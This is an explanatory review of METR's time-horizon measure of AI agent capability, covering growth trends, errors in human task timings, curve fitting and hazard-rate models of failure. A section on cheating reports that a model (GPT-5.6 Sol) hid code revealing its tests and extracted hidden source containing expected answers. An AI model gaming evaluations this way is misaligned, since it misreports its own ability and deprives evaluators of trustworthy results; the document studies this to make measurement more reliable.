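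In the original study, Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources, novelty and an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their success on the messier half improved about as fast as on the less messy half, with no sign of a plateau. This suggests that messiness lowers the time horizon at any given date but has little effect on how fast it grows. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, however, so this result may not carry over to tasks like designing an evaluation.

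Another check used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from public software projects. Horizons on these problems doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the main suite. The difference may come from the human times for SWE-bench Verified, which are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. These estimates seem too low, particularly for the easiest problems, which would make the weaker models' horizons look too short and growth look too fast.

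METR later compared horizons across domains beyond its usual mix of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could therefore have a horizon of a work week on software tasks but only minutes in another field.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* independently estimates time horizons on another benchmark. A single curve fits its data well from June 2023 to February 2026. Its human times are language models' estimates of how long a typical AI researcher would take without AI help, whereas people attempting METR's RE-Bench tasks could use language models. The main weakness is that nobody timed any people, so the agreement between the two trends provides only limited support.

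Agents succeed less often on companies' internal work than METR's headline figure might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

### Steady or accelerating growth

The doubling time stays constant if growth is a steady exponential, and gets shorter with each doubling if growth is *superexponential*. Growth may also have switched once to a faster pace and then stayed there. Forecasts depend heavily on which of these is true, because small differences in doubling time produce large differences in the time horizon within a year.

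| Tasks | Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.0 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | frontier models | 3.6 months | 10 times |

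Recent growth has been faster than the original trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, the frontier would have reached about 13 hours by November 2026, but it reached about 40. That is 3.7 doublings in 15 months, or one every four months. Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain the difference. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of those times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. He couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the result.

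It is less clear that growth is still speeding up. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is nearly the same as the estimate from the original tasks for models since 2024 and longer than the 89 days from Time Horizon 1.1. The comparison is rough because these estimates come from different tasks and models, but they look more like a single speed-up around 2024 than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

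Earlier observers were also cautious. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Lee doubted that anyone could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real, because the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

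METR defends the exponential on the grounds that it fitted models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The comparison leaves out most of the models that suggest faster growth, because they were released later. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of a slowdown.

There is a theoretical argument for superexponential growth. Kwa and colleagues point out that a future general AI could technically have an infinite horizon, if it could complete tasks of any length. A horizon with a constant doubling time never becomes infinite, so the doubling time would have to shrink at some stage. The argument doesn't establish when that would start, and it gives no reason to expect it at a horizon of hours or weeks.

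The scenario *AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, predicted more specifically that the 80% horizon would follow a superexponential curve and reach four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve. Mythos Preview then reached four hours on METR's revised tasks, within months of the predicted date. However, the scenario, by Naam's account, had models completing tasks that take people months by late 2026, while METR measured about a week. So growth has been faster than the original seven-month trend but slower than the best-known forecast of acceleration.

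*METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the faster pace since 2024 is temporary and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of spending on computing. A company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning while that share is small, but once the share is large, the spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The November update shows no return to the old pace so far.

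The doubling time could keep falling if agents speed up the research that produces better agents. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic and published its report on November 5, 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

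That estimate uses an index of general capability instead of time horizons. Naam describes a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the related Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If the rule held, an index rising twice as fast would halve the doubling time. But the rule comes from models in METR's earlier sample, and a single company's index can rise quickly while the company catches up with competitors. Naam says catching up explains much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

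The case for acceleration also depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz acknowledges that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic removed it from the published report, as Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

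Horizons in 2027 should help to distinguish the two views. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as a milestone, and their original trend implied that models would reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach it around the middle of 2027 if the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, and by March if it immediately fell to half that. These dates are less than four months apart, or about one doubling, and a single horizon estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Distinguishing the two views would therefore require results from several models on tasks long enough to make them fail.

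## How reliable the time-horizon estimates are

The effect of an error in METR's estimates depends on which tasks it affects. If the human time for every task were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, but the growth rate wouldn't change. An error in only the longest tasks would change the growth rate, most of all in recent years.

### Errors in the human times

METR recruited most of the people it timed on its HCAST tasks through its employees' professional networks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin counts 140 people and 286 successful attempts in the original study, or about three successes per task.

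The people timed were unfamiliar with the tasks, which lengthened their times. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit. When METR compared contractors with its own engineers on problems in its own code, the engineers were five to 18 times faster. If human times were measured at the engineers' speed, a 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and two hours 24 minutes.

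METR accepts that its task times probably overstate how long an expert needs, but it reasonably argues that a newcomer is the fair comparison because the agents also lack context.

Other choices make the human times shorter. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Thomas Kwa says in his METR note on the measure's limits that the task lengths would rise if a failed attempt of several hours counted as evidence that the task takes even longer. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would add about 25%.

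The longest tasks have the least reliable timings, since METR estimated the lengths of 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1. Such estimates can be badly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

In a note for METR (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimated times within a factor of four. Random errors like these don't simply cancel out, because many tasks rank among the longest due to listed times that are too high, and a model that solves them gets too long a horizon.

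To estimate how much random error in the task lengths inflates the horizons, Barry added more error, measured how far the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to a dataset with no error. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, and he can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. The horizons of models released before Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

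That pattern weakens the evidence for recent acceleration. In the published figures, the longest horizon doubled every three months over the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. With Barry's correction, it doubled every four and a half months.

The long-run trend is much more reliable, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. If the times for the longest tasks were three times too high and those for the shortest were right, the increase in time horizon from GPT-2 to o3 would be 1,100-fold instead of 3,300-fold, and the doubling time would be about 240 days instead of 207. Kwa makes the same argument, but relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that a consistent error in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration of 2025.

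### Too few tasks at the top

The interval for Opus 4.6 is as wide as five to 66 hours partly because no task in Time Horizon 1.1 takes more than 30 hours, so the data do little to limit how high the estimate can go. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote of the result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR later warned about measurements above 16 hours because of the same lack of long tasks.

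These intervals understate the true uncertainty. Witkin points out that METR's bootstrap resamples tasks and runs but treats each task's human time as exact. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, though, so a comparison between two models is somewhat more precise than either model's horizon estimate alone.

A few tasks can change a time-horizon estimate by hours. Barry recalculated the horizons without the tasks that METR has made public. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 completed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had always failed it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimization problems.

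*How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite also had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and on none between two and four, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. With so few tasks, a developer that happened to train on similar problems could lengthen its model's horizon considerably without making the model better at other work.

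The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 suite raise the ceiling, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates too.

### Token budgets, scaffolds and the choice of tasks

A time horizon also depends on the agent's token budget. Kwa and colleagues gave each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off. This works only if the success rate does level off, and Cunningham's survey of capability measures for METR (2026) describes many tasks on which scores keep rising as the budget grows. The UK AI Security Institute, which the survey quotes, caps its agents at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap they succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Two horizons are therefore comparable only if the agents had similar budgets, or budgets so large that more tokens wouldn't have changed the results.

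The scaffold seems to matter less. When METR replaced its own testing software with the institute's, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The difference in scores was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and o3. On the newer set of tasks, each of the three models METR compared had almost the same horizon in both systems.

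The choice of tasks has a larger effect, as the revised horizons in Time Horizon 1.1 showed, and Barry considers it the biggest source of uncertainty. Kwa says there may be a selection bias because METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. Any task with automatic scoring can also be used for training, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies' training environments to avoid overstating what models can do elsewhere.

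### Fitting the curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software. The software had penalized steep curves in proportion to the square of the slope β, so every model's curve came out a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length and to 80% success at a shorter one. METR found that the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

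Curves can be too flat even without the penalty. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but good models occasionally fail them. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success counts so heavily against the fit that the software flattens the whole curve. Barry showed the effect by changing the record of Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded in every run on tasks under 15 minutes. The changed record was strictly better, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

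Barry tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results it had not been fitted to.

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (METR's published estimate) | 12 hours |
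| Every run on tasks under 15 minutes counts as a success | 9 hours |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks and correction for errors | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Each of these changes lowers the estimate, so 12 hours is probably too high. The new estimates are all still within METR's interval, though, and even the lowest is well above GPT-5's three hours.

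Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned a different assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's formula implies that multiplying a task's human time by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let the data decide. In the fuller of their two models, which they fitted to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, the chance of success depends on a system's ability and a task's difficulty:

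log(chance of success / chance of failure) = ability − β × difficulty

difficulty = f(log of human time) + family effect + task effect

The function f is a *spline*, a smooth curve that can bend but never falls. The family effect lets a group of similar tasks be harder or easier than their length suggests, and the task effect does the same for a single task.

The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Both of Nguyen and Fithian's models did better than the logistic with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy when tested on task families left out of the fitting. The estimates changed most for six systems with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some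 moved outside METR's confidence intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

Their ability scores, which don't depend on converting difficulty into minutes, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly when put on the same scale. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of how models' ability on these tasks has grown, even where the number of minutes is doubtful. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily beyond 30 hours. If there were another flat stretch between a day and a week, a modest improvement in ability could make horizons jump from a day to a week.

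Differences between tasks are a greater problem for the 80% horizon, which can mean the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time either on tasks of average difficulty for that length or on tasks of that length picked at random. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and β is 1. Suppose also that half of all tasks are as easy for the agent as average tasks a fifth as long, and the other half are as hard as average tasks five times as long. The 80% horizon is then 30 minutes for a task of average difficulty but only about 14 minutes for a random one, because the hard tasks lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

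The real spread is larger. In a statistical model of METR's data that gives every task its own difficulty, the two definitions give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about ten. METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length together, easy and hard, which brings its published 80% horizons closer to the second definition, so this gap doesn't mean they are ten times too long. Part of the spread also comes from errors in the human times, since a task that takes people two hours but is listed as 30 minutes looks unusually hard. Barry's adjustments mostly raise the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore uncertain by a larger factor than the 50% horizon, and it is unclear whether the published estimates are too long or too short.

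### Cheating and unusable solutions

These calculations assume that the record of successes and failures is accurate, but reward hacking makes it unreliable. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same kind of scaffold. In some runs, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would face. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

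| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Scoring a cheating run as either a failure or a success requires an assumption about whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Leaving these runs out avoids that assumption but removes all the data for several long tasks, which the estimate needs most. METR doesn't regard any of the three resulting estimates as robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make even the lowest estimate too high. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the estimated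 horizon may depend partly on that wording.

An agent can also pass the tests honestly and still produce work that nobody would use. METR reports that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. According to a summary in METR's *Notes* of a March 2026 study, the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the SWE-bench Verified changes that passed the tests.

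A loss of that size greatly shortens a time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of all passing solutions regardless of task length, an agent's acceptance rate could never rise above 50%, so it would have no 50% horizon. The share of rejected work is probably smaller on very short tasks, where less can go wrong, but converting a horizon for passing tests into one for acceptable work requires measuring that share at each task length.

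METR cautions that these agents received no human feedback, which a person submitting the same change would normally get. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only another round of revision. The result is still relevant to self-correction, because an agent that stops once the tests pass has received no signal that anything is wrong.

### Which criticisms hold up

Witkin argues that METR's time-horizon graph can't be fixed. His best argument is that errors in the human times could inflate the growth rate, contrary to the usual defense that they don't affect it. Experts could hardly do a one-minute task much faster than METR's contractors did, but they might do a long one in a fraction of the time. The real differences in length between short and long tasks would then be smaller than METR's estimates, and time horizons would be growing more slowly.

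This criticism is still valid, but its effect on the long-run trend is limited. Suppose a suitable expert needed only one eighteenth of the listed time for the longest tasks in the original study, and the listed times for the shortest tasks were right. That is the most extreme ratio METR found in its own code. The doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 320, and horizons would still have grown about 180-fold between GPT-2 and o3. Over a few months, however, an error of that size could create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

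Witkin's objection to the pay is weaker. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour, so slower work earned more, and he argues that this inflated the times. But the fastest person on each task also received a bonus equal to their hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. On a task that averaged four hours, someone earning $75 an hour would get an extra $300 for finishing first. With about three people per task, people had a realistic chance of winning the bonus. The pay may have slowed some people down, but there is no evidence of how much.

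Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers in training. Of the 35 HCAST task families he could check, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. Barry's recalculation with private tasks addresses much of this concern, since most horizons hardly changed. Some doubt remains because Barry counts fewer HCAST tasks as public than Witkin's figures suggest.

Witkin wanted METR to lead with its results on the messiest half of its tasks, where no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. But a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks are, and those models date from early 2025 or before. His broader criticism of the tasks' realism holds, since they rarely penalize a single mistake and involve no other people, and agents do less well in the workplace than their time horizons suggest.

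Typical errors in the human times are a factor of three or four, while the measured increase in time horizon is more than a thousandfold, so the data do constrain the long-run growth rate. Witkin is therefore wrong when he goes further in the comments on his article at Transformer and says that we should learn nothing from the graph except that AI is getting better at software engineering.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, object that a 50% success rate is a low standard. An employee who failed at half of all assignments would soon be fired, and an employer who can't tell which half is good has to check everything. METR answers that a higher threshold is hard to measure. Kwa estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no broken ones. If faulty scoring made 2% of the tasks impossible, every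 model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

METR also points out that the 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate. This is weaker support than it seems, because METR derives both horizons from a curve with only two parameters. Kwa acknowledges that doing better on very hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. The complaint doesn't refute the growth of the 50% horizon, but it still limits what a horizon means for anyone who wants to delegate work. Nobody has shown that the 99% horizon is growing equally fast.

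Another complaint, which a commenter at Transformer attributes to Marcus, is that the trend wouldn't extend beyond software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is evidence against this. It drew on nine existing benchmarks and found exponential trends in other fields, though their rates differed. The time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months.

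The horizons themselves differ far more between domains. Kwa reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success rate, which Kwa can't explain. Price is a rough stand-in for hours of work, so task length may predict success poorly even within software. Witkin replies that the other benchmarks share METR's flaws, since many of their task lengths are guesses and companies train heavily for these benchmarks. The evidence supports the claim that horizons are growing in many domains, but not that one horizon applies to all of them.

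### Measuring in dollars instead of hours

Cunningham and colleagues at METR (2026) have proposed an alternative that deals with two of these weaknesses, pass-or-fail scoring and unspecified budgets. The *expenditure horizon* is the largest budget at which an agent achieves at least as much as people would with the same money. Agents usually make quick progress and then slow down, while people start slowly and keep improving, so above that budget people achieve more.

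Cunningham and colleagues' test case was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. They estimated that a further 1% speedup would take about 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and a language model's estimates of the work behind each record.

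They then let six models continue from a record of about 86 seconds, spending up to $10,000 on each run over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had expenditure horizons of zero. Their apparent gains disappeared when the researchers timed the solutions again, because the models had mistaken random variation for improvement. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and had made training about 1.3% faster by the time it had spent $3,300. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest.

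The measure uses more of the information in each run, since a 1% speedup counts for more than a 0.5% one. It also includes the cost of experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the spending in most runs. But it still depends on an uncertain human baseline. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would be $120 if people needed $1,000 for a 1% speedup, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000.

The method doesn't remove the problem of scoring either. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 came from changes worth keeping, and rejected others as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. The method also requires work with a numerical goal and fairly steady progress, which rules out most of the judgment tasks that METR added in November. Once an agent outperforms people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the expenditure horizon is undefined. In that case,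 METR suggests comparing what agents and people spend to reach the same score.

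## What success curves and repeated runs reveal about when agents fail

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent fails half the time, but it doesn't show when during a task the agent goes wrong. If errors accumulate, the failure rate should rise as a run continues. If the agent mostly struggles at the start, or gets better at repairing errors as it learns about the task, a run that has started well should be fairly unlikely to fail later. Several researchers have tried to distinguish these patterns by examining how success declines with task length.

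They use the *hazard*, the chance that a run fails at a given point if it hasn't failed already. Suppose 100 runs start a long job, and 20 fail in the first hour and 16 in the second. Fewer runs failed in the second hour, but only 80 were left, so the hazard was 20% in both hours. If eight had failed in the second hour instead, the hazard would have dropped to 10%.

METR's data give the outcome of each run and the time its task takes a human, but don't track runs hour by hour, so researchers infer the hazard by comparing tasks of different lengths. If an agent completes 50% of two-hour tasks and 40% of three-hour tasks, they treat the difference as runs that failed in the third hour of human time, which gives a hazard of 20% for that hour.

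### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. Success then declines the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% time horizon is the agent's *half-life*. With h for the half-life and t for a task's human time:

probability of success = (1/2)^(t/h)

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate p and taking logarithms gives the longest task the agent can complete at that rate:

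t = h × ln(p) / ln(1/2)

For p = 80%, t is 0.32 times h, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. As a rough check, succeeding on three such stretches in a row has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. The formula is the same as the one for independent errors at every step, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

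Ord reasons that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task. His model gives the same success rate whether an hour's work is treated as one task or as six ten-minute tasks. It also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

If the hazard halves every seven months, horizons at all success rates double every seven months. This would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. The 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the delay would be a little under two years.

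The evidence for a constant hazard was slight. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published success rates for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. He called for a formal comparison. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. The prediction was less accurate for GPT-5. Based on the 50% horizon that tdko relayed, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR's figure was 25.

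The people METR timed fit the constant-hazard model less well. They succeeded on about half of tasks at the 1.5-hour mark, which under a constant hazard implies about 6% at 12 hours. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting subtasks that had gone wrong, but also that the curve might have this shape only because it combines people of different ability.

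### Hazards that seem to fall

In January 2026, Fergus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a *Weibull* curve, a standard tool for studying lifetimes. It adds a second number, the shape k, to Ord's formula:

probability of success = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Zhao reports that Hamilton found k to be near 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Each time the agent gets twice as far into a task, the hazard drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and by about a third if k is 0.37.

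Ord accepted this and withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wasn't enough, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the simpler one. He also noted that k had stayed at around 0.6 as models improved, while the hazard had shrunk at every task length. Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, the pattern expected if its k were closer to that of humans, yet its estimated k was close to that of other agents. Ord found this puzzling and suspected it was noise.

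The choice of curve matters little near the 50% horizon but a great deal far from it. METR's curve is *log-logistic*, meaning it is logistic in the logarithm of time. The following calculation compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on an 80-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.4% |
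| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 11% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds | 9% |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 22% |

A falling hazard therefore implies higher reliability on long tasks but lower reliability on short ones. For the curves Hamilton fitted, Ord reports that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic's value. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but he finds the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. The bottom row of the table supports him, since it is implausible to conclude from METR's data that skilled people are 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than half a second.

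### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Zhao objects that a success curve can't show a falling hazard, however accurately METR measures the curve, because the tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours.

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall |
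|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 16 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

The hazard stays at 50% per hour on the hard tasks and about 4% per hour on the easy ones. But the last column alone gives a hazard of 27% in the first hour, an average of 15% per hour between the first and the fourth, and 5% per hour after that, so the agent seems to become much less likely to fail as it works. The overall hazard falls because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes, from a third at one hour to only 7% at four hours.

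A Weibull curve through the first and last rows has a k of about 0.53, even lower than the values Hamilton found for leading models. Zhao got almost the same figure, 0.532, by fitting the curve to simulated data that had a constant hazard within each task and a different mix of difficulties.

Demographers have known about the effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his 2025 paper, but not in his 2026 post. Zhao proved that a log-logistic success curve with a slope β of 1 or less can't rule out a rising hazard. Such a curve can always arise from a mixture of constant hazards. If each task has a Weibull hazard, the curve can also arise from any within-task k that is at least β. For example, a curve with β = 0.8 is compatible with a hazard that falls (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2).

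Tasks differ greatly in how much performance falls as they get longer. *Beyond pass@1* ran ten open models on 396 tasks, split equally among software engineering, web research and document processing. In software engineering, a score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The risk of failure in an hour of human work evidently varies widely with the kind of work, and a success curve that pools different kinds will flatten once the riskier tasks have mostly failed.

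### What a second run of the same task adds

Repeating a task helps separate differences between tasks from changes within a task. In the example above, the agent completes 45% of four-hour tasks. If every task were equally difficult, two runs of the same task would both succeed 20% of the time. With the mixture, both succeed 36% of the time, because the second run is likely to succeed when the task is easy.

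The agent's success rate on single runs of eight-hour tasks is also 36%, because under a constant hazard, two runs of a four-hour task expose the agent to the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult eight-hour task. The chance of succeeding in both of two runs at one length therefore equals the chance of succeeding in one run at twice that length, for any mixture of easy and hard tasks.

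If the hazard falls during a task, an agent that reaches the second half of the eight-hour task is less likely to fail there than it was in the first half. It is then more likely to complete the eight-hour task than to complete two four-hour tasks, and a single task has to be more than twice as long as a four-hour one before the agent's success rate drops to its rate of completing both. If the hazard rises, a task less than twice as long is enough. If failure times follow a Weibull distribution, the ratio of the two task lengths is 2^(1/k), so measuring it gives the shape parameter k.

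Zhao applied this test to METR's public runs on the original tasks and on Time Horizon 1.1. Across more than 600 combinations of model and analysis method, no 95% interval lay entirely above a factor of two. The data therefore contain no evidence of a falling hazard. However, the combinations overlap heavily, and Zhao doesn't take the result as evidence against a falling hazard.

Results for the leading models suggest the opposite. The table converts Zhao's estimates into the factor described above, using only pairs of runs that METR started in different batches. The first five rows come from the older set of tasks, and the last comes from Time Horizon 1.1.

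| Model | Factor (2 means a constant hazard) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.30 | 1.15 to 1.70 |
| o3 | 1.31 | 1.13 to 1.70 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 | 1.09 to 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.35 | 1.12 to 1.73 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.18 | 1.02 to 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.21 to 2.07 |

GPT-5 succeeds in both of two runs on four-hour tasks about as often as in a single run on five-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, the single-run tasks would have to be eight hours long to match. If Zhao's assumptions hold, the intervals for all five models in the older set exclude both a constant hazard and one that never rises on average.

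The result is less reliable on the newer tasks. Nine of the ten leading models have intervals below two when Zhao uses all pairs of runs and all tasks, but none does when he keeps only the tasks that METR timed with people. With the same restriction on the older tasks, three of five models still do. He hasn't identified the cause, though errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks could explain the difference.

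### The assumptions behind the test

Zhao assumes that runs of the same task are independent after accounting for the task's difficulty. But runs that METR launches together may share a faulty server, or the model may produce nearly the same text each time. The runs would then agree more often than independent runs would, and in Zhao's test this looks the same as a rising hazard. Comparing runs from different batches removes only the agreement that comes from sharing a batch. Zhao found no clear sign of such agreement, but in simulations his check for it detected a modest correlation only 5 to 13% of the time.

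The test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks, that METR's choice of tasks to rerun didn't depend on their difficulty, and that the overall success curve is log-logistic. Zhao couldn't confirm any of these assumptions from the data. Random error in the human times would probably raise the factor and so hide a rising hazard.

Reading k as a change in the hazard during a task also assumes that a four-hour task is like the first four hours of an eight-hour task. METR never observes one task at two lengths, so its data can't test this. Without the assumption, a high k shows only that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than its human time. For example, an eight-hour task may require a harder idea than a four-hour task, even if the risk of error doesn't rise from one hour to the next.

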